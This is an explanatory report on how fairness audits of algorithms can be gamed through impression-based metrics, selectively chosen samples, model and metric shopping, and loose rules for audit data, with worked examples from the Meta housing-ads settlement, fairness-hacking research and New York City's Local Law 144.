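A duplicate in Connecticut's profiling database was an error because the police had stopped the driver only once, but a repeated record in online advertising can be accurate. A platform logs an impression each time it displays an advert, so one person who sees the same advert five times produces five impressions. The advert's reach is the number of different user accounts that saw it. If a fairness metric compares groups by impressions, a platform can improve the result by showing an advert again to people who have already seen it.

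The best-documented metric of this kind comes from a 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over how it delivered housing adverts.

### How repetition closes a gap

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are eligible to see an advert for a flat, and all use the platform equally. The platform shows the advert once each to 600 men and 200 women. To even out the impressions, it could show the advert two more times to each of the same 200 women, or once each to 400 other women.

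| | First delivery | Same women see it twice more | 400 other women see it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions to men | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Impressions to women | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Women's share of impressions | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Men reached | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Women reached | 200 | 200 | 600 |

Both options add 400 impressions and bring the women's share to half, so a metric that uses only impressions scores them equally. But with repetition, 60% of the men and 20% of the women have seen the advert, as before.

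If the metric is meant to detect unequal access to housing adverts, this is masking, because the 40-point gap in access remains. It is less clearly padding, since every impression took place. Repetition can also have some value, since a woman who ignored the advert the first time might respond the third time. But if the aim is to equalise how many people learn about a flat, the metric should count the people reached.

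### The settlement and its formula

The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, in its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta's software relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to choose who saw housing adverts. Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, which a court approved six days later, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Act. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a new system for delivering housing adverts more evenly.

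The settlement's metric starts from the advert's eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. For each group g, it compares two shares:

eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts in the past 30 days to eligible users in g / impressions of all adverts in that time to all eligible users

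delivery ratio = impressions of this advert to users in g / all impressions of this advert

The difference between the two sets of shares is what the settlement calls variance:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This is not the usual statistical variance. It is the fraction of the advert's impressions that would have to move between groups to make the shares match. Meta calculates it separately for gender, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. An invented advert might have these figures for race:

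| | White | Hispanic | African American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivery ratio | 60% | 22% | 8% | 10% |
| Absolute difference | 5 points | 2 points | 7 points | 0 points |

The differences add up to 14 points, so the variance is 7%. That is within the settlement's looser threshold of 10%, although African American users received only about half the impressions that their eligible ratio implies. A group with an eligible ratio of 10% could receive no impressions without pushing the variance above 10%, as long as no other group's share fell below its eligible ratio.

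The comparison resembles demographic parity, but its baseline is each group's share of impressions rather than its share of people, so heavy users count for more. If 1,000 eligible men each saw 100 adverts last month and 1,000 eligible women each saw 300, the eligible ratio is 25% for men and 75% for women. A housing advert would then have zero variance if men received a quarter of its impressions.

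Meta had to meet targets for coverage, the percentage of housing adverts in a four-month reporting period whose variance was at or below 5% or 10%. Individual adverts may therefore exceed these thresholds. The targets rose in steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by Guidehouse, the firm that reviews Meta's compliance, gives the final targets and the coverage for May to August 2024.

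| | Target, 300 or more impressions | Coverage | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

### How Meta's system changes who sees an advert

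Meta launched its new system, the Variance Reduction System, for US housing adverts in January 2023 and later voluntarily extended it to employment and credit adverts.

The system works through the auction that Meta runs whenever it has space to show a user an advert. Each competing advert gets a score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Advertisers usually set an overall budget and let Meta's software choose each bid. The Variance Reduction System multiplies that bid by a number that raises or lowers the advert's chance of winning.

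For example, a housing advert with a $2 bid, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.01 has a total value of 0.05, and loses to a rival advert at 0.055. Multiplying the bid by 1.25 raises the total to 0.06, so the housing advert wins. Multiplying the bid by 0.75 instead lowers the total to 0.04.

Once enough people have seen an advert, the system measures its variance and repeats the measurement as the campaign continues. A machine-learning model then raises or lowers bids to reduce the variance. It predicts which adjustment will do this from the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, without receiving the viewer's race or gender. Meta does not tell advertisers what the adjustments were or what they cost.

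### What the terms would allow

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without improving anyone's access to housing adverts. They object in part to the use of impressions, because an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance by gender if the eligible audience is half men and half women. They recommend measuring reach instead.

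Meta's privacy rules would exclude some extreme cases, because according to Guidehouse, Meta leaves an advert's impressions out of the race calculation if its audience contains fewer than ten unique users. The example has 101 people, so this rule would not exclude it.

Imana and colleagues also object that coverage counts every advert above the minimum equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. With a target of 81%, Meta could leave the largest 19% of adverts uncorrected. They estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political adverts from 2024, for which Meta publishes data on spending and impressions. The largest 19% accounted for about 1.03 billion of the 1.3 billion impressions, or 79%, compared with about 250 million for a random 19%. The calculation assumes that housing adverts vary in size as political ones do.

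The coverage figures give some evidence against this kind of selection. In every row of the table, coverage was higher for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than for the set that also included smaller adverts. Meta therefore did not meet its targets by correcting adverts with 300 to 1,000 impressions and neglecting all the larger ones. But a single category for everything above 1,000 could still hide poor results among the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for adverts of different sizes.

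Their remaining objection is that the terms permit levelling down, which means reaching parity by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In the flat example, the platform could have stopped after showing the advert to 200 men. That would also have produced zero variance, but 400 men would have missed the advert and no more women would have seen it. The settlement does not require the total number of impressions or people reached to stay the same.

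In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) repeats these objections in plain language for Upturn, a group that works on justice in technology. Ebadolahi adds that fairness goals should not depend on past advert delivery, as the eligible ratio does. Two of the study's co-authors gave feedback on the explainer, so it does not independently confirm their analysis.

### Tests with and without the system

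Imana and colleagues then tested what Meta's system did in practice. As outsiders, they could not turn it on or off directly, but they inferred from public statements that it activates when an advertiser declares that an advert concerns housing. They therefore ran the same advert twice, once labelled as housing and once without the label. They couldn't use real housing adverts, because Meta requires advertisers to label those and may reject unlabelled ones.

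The researchers chose six adverts whose delivery they expected to be uneven: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for education, one for insurance and one for a financial product. For the audiences, they uploaded lists of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Because Meta doesn't report viewers' race, they listed only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others, so that they could tell a viewer's race from their location.

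Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The two versions went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. With six adverts, separate tests for race and gender, and three repetitions of each, there were 36 pairs.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Race: pairs with variance above 10% | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
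| Race: pairs with variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Gender: pairs with variance below 5% | 15 of 18 | Most, with further reductions in some pairs |

The system clearly made delivery more even for race, but for gender there was little left to correct. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the adverts that ran with the system on, which almost guarantees that those adverts look close to the baseline. They could partly check the estimates against the listed people whom Meta matched to real accounts. About 43% of those people were Black, nearly the same as the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. For men, both figures were 45%.

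The system appeared to have much less effect when Meta extended it to employment and credit adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as housing, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, 55–60% did, close to the 60–65% without any label. Variance stayed above 10% under both the employment and credit labels. This comparison used one advert and three audiences, and Meta was not legally required to meet the housing targets in the other categories.

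### The effect on reach and cost

Across the 36 pairs, the system reduced average reach by 9.82% and increased the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Imana and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these averages, and in some pairs the effect was reversed. The two figures are also linked, because if an advert spends its whole $20 and reaches 10% fewer people, the cost per person must rise by about 11%.

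Each version had its own audience, so it may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Three repetitions reduce that problem but do not remove it. If the housing label affects delivery in any way besides activating the system, the comparison includes that effect too. All the campaigns were small and ran in one state, with adverts that were not for housing. The results are good evidence that the system can reduce reach, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much more a typical landlord or estate agent pays.

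The closer analysis of the hair product advert showed levelling down. In four of its six pairs, both groups compared had lower reach with the system on. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain in the other. The researchers later corrected an error in the figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions.

The experiments provide evidence only for lost reach, higher cost and some levelling down. They do not show that Meta padded its impression counts. Imana and colleagues did not report that the system showed adverts more often to the same people, or claim that Meta intended it to. They attribute the lower reach to the system making impressions scarcer and more expensive. This suggests that the same money buys fewer impressions, whereas padding would require extra ones. The terms would still permit repetition and the exclusion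 of the largest adverts.

### Splitting the budget between groups

The loss of reach might have been unavoidable if delivery was to be more even. To test this, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 pairs.

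In the vast majority of pairs, the split budget reached more people in each group and cost less per person. The researchers conclude that the loss of reach came from Meta's design, not the settlement's goal. They warn that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, since one group may cost more to reach than another. They present the method as a benchmark, not a finished replacement.

Housing advertisers could not adopt it themselves. They may not know the race of the people they want to reach, and the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected characteristics. Meta would have to split the budget for them, using the race estimates it already makes for the Variance Reduction System. The number of campaigns would also grow quickly with each additional characteristic.

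### What the reviewer could check

Meta says the system works as agreed. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, said the system makes "the actual audience that sees an ad" more like the eligible audience. Readers could take "audience" to mean the people in each group, but the compliance metric counts impressions.

The independent reviewer is Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays. The Justice Department consented to the choice. In all five reports published between June 2023 and October 2024, Guidehouse verified that Meta had met every target, sometimes by a narrow margin. In the first period, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), 56.7% of adverts with more than 1,000 impressions had a variance for race of 5% or less. The target for that period was 54.3%.

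For each advert, Meta gave Guidehouse, the reviewer, a coded identifier, the start and end dates, the variance, and the eligible and actual impressions by gender and estimated race. The data did not include how many unique people saw the advert or what the advertiser paid. Guidehouse could therefore have checked whether the adverts that missed the thresholds were unusually large, but not whether repeated impressions had replaced new viewers.

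Guidehouse recalculated coverage from these totals and got exactly the same percentages as Meta. This confirms the arithmetic, but an error in the totals would have affected both calculations equally. Guidehouse had no access to records of individual impressions, so it tested Meta's process on invented data with 10 million users and 10,000 housing adverts, comparing Meta's sampling, race estimates and totals with its own. This is a useful check on the software but cannot confirm who saw the real adverts. Imana and colleagues suggest that reviewers also run test adverts.

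Guidehouse also examined several ways the calculation could make Meta's results look better than they were. Meta adds random noise to the race totals to protect users' privacy, and in the first report this noise made its results look worse. On the invented data, it raised average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9%. The calculation also leaves out some impressions because the user's gender or location is unknown. In its 2024 report, Guidehouse counted every advert with a large discrepancy from these omissions as a failure. The largest resulting drop in coverage was from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target.

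The rule for which adverts to count also changed. In 2023, coverage included only adverts that started and finished within the same four-month period, so a campaign that ran from April to May was never counted. From 2024, Meta counted each advert in the period in which it finished.

The reviewer lacked data on reach mainly because of the choice of metric. The settlement required Meta to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and the court could resolve disputes over what that included. However, verifying a target for impressions does not require a count of the people reached. Broader access to data would not have made reach part of the test unless the parties had also changed the target.

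Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no extension or early termination. The latest compliance report on the page covers adverts up to August 2024, so the page has no reports for almost two years of the scheduled term. Unless the court extended the term, Meta's obligation to meet the targets has expired.

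## How a favourable sample comes to be chosen

The lender's hand-picked samples reached parity although every row in them was accurate. Instead of picking rows one by one, the lender can also draw random samples until one looks good, or try different models, groups and metrics on the same data and report the best result.

### Leaving out real refusals

Group B has 100 approvals and 300 refusals. If the lender leaves out d of the refusals, the group's selection rate becomes 100/(400 − d). Group A's rate stays at 50%, so the disparate impact ratio reaches a target t when:

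100/(400 − d) = 0.5t

d = 400 − 200/t

The lender can reach a ratio of 0.8 by leaving out 150 of group B's 300 refusals, which raises the group's approval rate to 100/250, or 40%. Parity requires leaving out 200. If the lender leaves out approvals from group A instead, it has to remove fewer records, about 110 for a ratio of 0.8 and 133 for parity.

An auditor who requests all the records and knows from another source that 400 people in group B applied will notice if some are missing. If the auditor requests only a sample, most records are expected to be missing, so knowing the total doesn't help detect whether records were left out selectively.

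The omission can also result from a rule that looks neutral. Suppose the lender removes incomplete applications before the audit, and the only incomplete applications are half of those it refused from group B. The ratio rises to 0.8, although nobody looked at an applicant's group or decision. If the rule also removed half of group A's refusals, the approval rates would be 67% for group A and 40% for group B, and the ratio would be 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from the rule's uneven effect on the two groups.

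### Drawing again until a sample passes

A random sample can also be favourable by luck. Suppose a larger lender has many thousands of applicants and the same approval rates, 50% and 25%. It draws n records at random from each group. The sample has a ratio of at least 0.8 if group B's sample rate is at least 0.8 times group A's, which means that this difference is zero or more:

D = (group B's sample rate) − 0.8 × (group A's sample rate)

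On average, D is 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.15. To find how far it strays from that average, note that the variance of a sample rate is r(1 − r)/n, where r is the true rate. Multiplying a rate by 0.8 multiplies its variance by 0.8². The two samples are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of D = (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.8² × 0.5 × 0.5)/n = 0.3475/n

The square root, 0.589/√n, is the standard error, or the typical size of the chance variation. With 100 records per group it is 0.059, so D must be 0.15/0.059 = 2.54 standard errors above its average for the sample to pass. If D is normally distributed, the chance of that is about 0.55%.

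If each draw passes with probability p, k independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.0055, the chance that at least one of 100 draws passes is 1 − 0.9945^100, or about 42%.

| Records per group | Standard error of D | Standard errors needed to pass | Chance that one draw passes | Chance that at least one of 100 draws passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.132 | 1.14 | 13% | Over 99.9% |
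| 100 | 0.059 | 2.54 | 0.55% | 42% |
| 400 | 0.029 | 5.09 | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.01% |

The normal curve is an approximation, and an exact count for 20 records per group gives 13.5%. The chances are lower for the original lender, because 100 records are a quarter of each of its groups, and samples that take a large share of a group vary less. One draw of 100 records per group would pass about 0.17% of the time, and at least one of 100 such draws would pass about 15% of the time.

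The sample that passes is a real random draw, and the auditor cannot tell from its rows that the lender discarded 99 others. Publishing the random seed, the number that lets someone else repeat the draw, does not solve this, because the lender could have tried several seeds and disclosed only one that gave a good result. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (January 2026) makes the same point about explanations of individual decisions. Having the auditor pick the seed would prevent this kind of selection.

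Rerunning an audit can also change its conclusion when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on US census data that compared several ways of training a model in order to recommend one. Two runs with different seeds led to different recommendations in 53.8% of comparisons. This figure reflects randomness in both training and the choice of rows to audit, because the seed affected both. Someone who reruns such an audit for an innocent reason, such as a software error, will often have two different recommendations to choose from.

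A lender can deliberately search for a favourable sample rather than rely on chance. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) considers an auditee that picks its subsample by optimising the metric the auditor will compute.

### Choosing a model by its score on one sample

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe a similar problem in the choice of models, which they call discrimination hacking, or d-hacking. A company trains many models, measures each one on the same sample and picks the one with the lowest disparity. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until a result looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or accidental.

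The best score is misleading because each measured gap combines the model's true gap with a chance error, and picking the smallest gap favours models whose errors made the gap look smaller. Suppose the lender tests 20 models that all have a true gap of 25 points, using 100 applicants from each group. The typical error is 6.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 models would show a gap of about 13 points on average, but its gap on new applicants would average 25. Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller.

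To demonstrate d-hacking, Black and colleagues trained four common types of model on mortgage records from Boston and on a German credit dataset. They used Fairlearn's software to reduce the demographic parity gap between men and women. For each dataset they made ten random splits, training on 80% of the records and testing on the other 20%. Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets, but on its best split it looked like the fairest of the four.

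| Demographic disparity | Mortgages, average of ten splits | Mortgages, logistic regression's best split | German credit, average of ten splits | German credit, logistic regression's best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

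The mortgage result is more convincing than the German one. On the German data, the four models' averages are within about a point of each other, so it hardly matters which is "worst". Each German test set had only 200 people. If half were women and a model approved 70% of each sex, chance alone would typically move the gap by more than six points. The mortgage test sets had about 550 people, and logistic regression's average disparity was twice that of the other models. Its 13-point improvement on one split is probably too large to be only chance in the test set. The model was retrained for each split, so it may also have changed.

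In a second experiment, Black and colleagues tested models on a different population from the one they had trained on. Logistic regression trained on mortgages in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, had a disparity of 8.7% there and 30.6% in a more rural part of the region. They also tested income models trained in California on people in Tennessee. Disparity rose for all eight models across the two tests, and in each test the model that looked fairest at first was no longer the fairest on the new population. Because the populations differ, these increases need not be due to chance. A company that tests only on the original population has a favourable sample.

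Searching for a less discriminatory model is still worthwhile, and Black and colleagues support it. The danger is in using the same data to choose the model and to prove that it is fair. They recommend several safeguards:

- Developers should test fairness on many splits and report confidence intervals, as they already do for accuracy.
- Vendors should give customers a simple tool for testing fairness on their own data.
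- Companies should record every analysis they ran before choosing a model and dataset, and should register their planned tests in advance.
- Regulators could test models on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen.

The last of these does the most to stop a company from tuning its model to the test, but the test data would have to stay secret. Black and colleagues warn that models can overfit even to hidden test sets, and suggest replacing the data regularly or using several sets.

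### Changing the groups under comparison

An analyst can also keep the model and its decisions fixed but change the sensitive attributes or the metric used to assess fairness. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe two ways of doing this. In "intra-metric" fairness hacking, the analyst keeps one metric but adds or removes sensitive attributes, such as race, sex or age. In "inter-metric" fairness hacking, the analyst keeps the attribute and looks for a metric that gives the desired result.

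An analyst who tests enough attributes can nearly always find some with an apparent bias and others with none. One demonstration used a model that predicts how much health care people will use, based on a US survey of medical spending. The data had 134 attributes with two values each, such as widowed or not widowed. At a 5% significance threshold, 134 tests would produce about seven false alarms on average even if the model treated every group alike.

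The usual remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number. With 134 tests, a 5% threshold falls to about 0.04%, which widens the confidence interval around each gap. The table gives the results for race.

| Metric | Gap, percentage points | 95% interval for a single test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
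| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 |
| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 |
| Demographic parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 |

After the correction, only the demographic parity gap is clearly different from zero. (Meding and Hagendorff's text names the error rate instead, but their own intervals contradict it.)

Correcting for multiple tests protects a company from false accusations, but it can also help a company hide a real gap. Meding and Hagendorff point out that a company may want a result that is not significant. It could test race along with 133 attributes that nobody asked about, correct for all 134 tests, and report no significant difference in equal opportunity. The extra tests would hide the gap much as padding does, even though every record and calculation was correct.

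More recent audit methods also correct for multiple tests. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which describes an audit tool for hiring software, makes up to 90 comparisons in its example. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that it flags. The tool then combines the comparisons into a risk score:

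risk score = (3 × failures + borderline results)/(3 × all comparisons)

A score of 0.30 or more counts as high risk, and a score below 0.15 as low. Ten failures in 30 comparisons give a score of 0.33. If someone added 60 comparisons that the software was sure to pass, the score would fall to 0.11 with the same ten failures. A correction or score of this kind is only reliable if someone sets the list of comparisons before the results are known.

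According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), standard metrics often flag differences in small intersectional groups, such as older Black women, that are essentially noise, while rigid thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups. The paper proposes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Without that figure, a reader may take "no significant gap" as evidence of parity when the group was too small to test.

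### Changing the metric or the subset

For the inter-metric version, Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 metrics for race on the same medical data. Four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. For widowhood, the split was two to ten. These counts reflect only the direction of each difference, which can be due to chance when the difference is small. Meding and Hagendorff also simulated a model that was far more accurate for one group than the other. After they corrected for running 12 tests, three of the metrics, including demographic parity, still showed no bias.

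An analyst can get nearly as much freedom from a single metric by changing the people it covers. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 models to predict which low-income Americans had public health insurance, then evaluated each in 28 ways. They varied three choices:

- whether to compare each racial group separately or white people with everyone else
- whether to leave out certain racial groups
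- whether to use all the test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens

The score was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, where 0 means equalized odds and 1 is the worst possible result. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 on the full data with all groups compared separately, and exactly 0 under another evaluation.

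The spread does not mean that the low scores were always wrong and the high ones right. One racial group made up only 0.01% of the data, so comparing every group separately could give a very poor score mainly because of noise. The study also covers only one prediction task. It is still strong evidence that a fairness score means little unless the reader knows who was included, how they were grouped, and how many other evaluations the analyst tried. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results and warn against using their method to search for the most favourable one.

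### When choosing a metric is legitimate

One objection to calling this "hacking" is that someone has to choose a metric, because a decision process normally can't satisfy them all. For example, a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend normally can't satisfy every fairness metric when the true rates of reoffending differ between two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
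| People the tool flags | 64 | 32 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 48 of 64 (75%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| People who do not reoffend but are flagged | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But people in group 1 who will not reoffend are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. This was essentially the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool for assessing defendants. The news organisation ProPublica objected in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Meding and Hagendorff use the dispute to illustrate inter-metric fairness hacking, without accusing either side of doing it intentionally.

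Experts have not settled which metric to use. Putman, Lewis and Rudoler surveyed 329 articles in *How is fairness measured in practice?* and found no apparent consensus on which tools suit which situations. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) also says the right metric depends on context and is "highly debated", but that US courts will probably favour demographic parity because existing rules already compare selection rates.

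As the objection says, a company may have good reasons to prefer one metric to another, but this does not justify choosing the metric after seeing which one the company passes. Meding and Hagendorff reply that each metric rests on a moral assumption that suits some situations better than others. An analyst can therefore choose and defend a metric before looking at the results. They are less sure whether the analyst should also report the other metrics. Publishing every metric may confuse readers with contradictory results, but it also exposes assumptions that the analyst might prefer to hide. They say that an analyst who publishes all the results should explain why some do not count.

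Disclosure alone is a weaker safeguard than choosing the metric before seeing the results. A lender could calculate a dozen metrics, pick the most flattering, and then write a sincere-sounding defence of it. Even if the defence were correct, the passing result would be much weaker evidence than if the lender had named the metric in advance.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, metrics and rules for excluding data before running the analysis. It works best if the data do not exist yet or the analyst has not seen them. A lender already has its records, so it could try every metric in private and then preregister the one that favours it most. Black and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration has important limits outside experiments. The lender's commitment would be more credible if it covered next year's applicants, or if the auditor chose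 the metric.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose a protocol for auditing insurance prices in which the auditor fixes every choice before examining the data, including the fairness criterion, the factors that may legitimately affect prices, the acceptable gap, the sampling plan and the statistical formula. The choice of formula changed the result when they tested 34 Illinois car insurers for using other variables as proxies for race. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers, while their corrected formula flagged 16. The data covered postcode areas rather than individual customers, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any insurer.

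Their protocol also reverses the burden of proof. In an ordinary significance test, a company passes unless the test detects a gap, so a small sample helps it. Huang and Hooker start by assuming that the gap is too large. A company passes only if the whole confidence interval is within the permitted range, and fails only if the whole interval is outside it. Any other result counts as "insufficient information". *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which tests many groups at once, instead starts by assuming that each group's gap is acceptable and looks for evidence that it is not. That is a reasonable way to look for violations, but the absence of a flag does not establish that a group's gap is acceptable.

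The reversed burden of proof would stop most of the lucky draws described earlier. Suppose an auditor applied it to loan approvals and required the ratio of the two groups' approval rates to be between 0.8 and 1.25. If a sample had 100 records per group and both approval rates were exactly 50%, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.79 to 1.26. The sample would fail despite its perfect parity, because the interval extends beyond the permitted range.

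Preregistration is also starting to appear in tests of language models. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, plan to test whether models treat people from Iraq's regions and religious communities alike, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. They fixed the hypotheses, metrics, exclusions and corrections before running any model, and know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that did so. They calculated that with 50 pairs, if a model answers one prompt and refuses the other in 15 of them, the refusal test could reliably detect only a very lopsided split among those 15, about 84% to 16%. There are no model results yet.

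*Auditing the Audit* (2026), a preregistered study of bias benchmarks, amended its registration after three days. The amendment dropped one of three models, cancelled a check by human reviewers and withdrew the claims that depended on it. The researchers also found two problems with the audit only after registering it, and labelled all later analyses exploratory. The registration let readers see what had changed and discount the results accordingly.

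None of these rules protects an audit if the auditee can still choose the rows. If the lender supplied everything except 200 of group B's refusals, a test like Huang and Hooker's would give a 90% interval of about 0.87 to 1.15. The lender would pass, even if the auditor had registered the metric, threshold and formula months earlier.

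## Who chooses the data under existing audit rules

New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software but leaves most choices about data to employers, software vendors and auditors. US employment law and the EU's AI Act restrict those choices in other ways.

### What New York's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Such tools include software that scores applicants or recommends whom to interview. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the details in a rule and began enforcing the law in July 2023.

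The auditor reports the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor also reports each group's disparate impact ratio, which the rule calls an impact ratio, by comparing its selection rate with that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a poor result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

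If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. That share can differ greatly from the share of the group that gets interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each sex score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 scorers, and 30 of them are men, women's interview rate is a third of men's.

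### Which records the auditor receives

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not be employed by, or have a financial interest in, the employer or vendor. These conditions make the auditor independent, but the data can still come from the employer or vendor, as it does in the rule's own examples. The rule does not require the auditor to draw the sample or compare it with the employer's full records.

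The audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real candidates. According to guidance from the City of New York, the law does not specify which historical data to use, and an audit limited to one region or period "should explain why". An employer with a poor ratio in one region could therefore leave that region out and give a reason.

The records may also come from other employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution and doesn't require the employers to have been hiring for the same kind of job.

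| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own candidates | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.5 |
| Other employers' candidates | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1 |
| All candidates together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

Local Law 144 requires an audit of the tool, so the other 1,800 records belong in the table. Pooling lets small employers take part in an audit with enough data to produce meaningful results. In an audit of this employer alone, those records would have the same effect as padding because, although real, they describe someone else's decisions. The 0.95 on this employer's website can therefore mislead a job applicant who reads it as a description of this employer.

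If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines as any data that is not historical data. An employer that has enough records of its own may not use test data. The city has not defined "statistically significant", so the auditor decides what qualifies. The city has also set no standards for test data, but the published summary must explain why the auditor used it and where it came from.

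### How a permitted exclusion changes the table

The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's sample audit of 2,571 candidates, white men have the highest selection rate of the 14 combinations of sex and race. The four combinations small enough to leave out include those with the lowest impact ratios.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
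|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 87 | 37 | 42.5% | 0.815 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The 17 Native American women are 0.7% of the sample and have the only ratio below 0.8, so if the auditor excludes them, every remaining ratio passes the four-fifths rule. Their small number is a good statistical reason to exclude them, since one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the auditor's justification, the number of women and their selection rate, so a reader could calculate the omitted ratio by dividing their rate of 41.2% by the highest group's rate of 52.2%.

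Excluding a small group can also change the other groups' ratios. If the tool had selected 12 of those 17 women (71%), they would have had the highest selection rate, and the ratio for Black men would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.60. If the auditor then left the women out of the comparison altogether, the ratio for Black men would return to 0.81.

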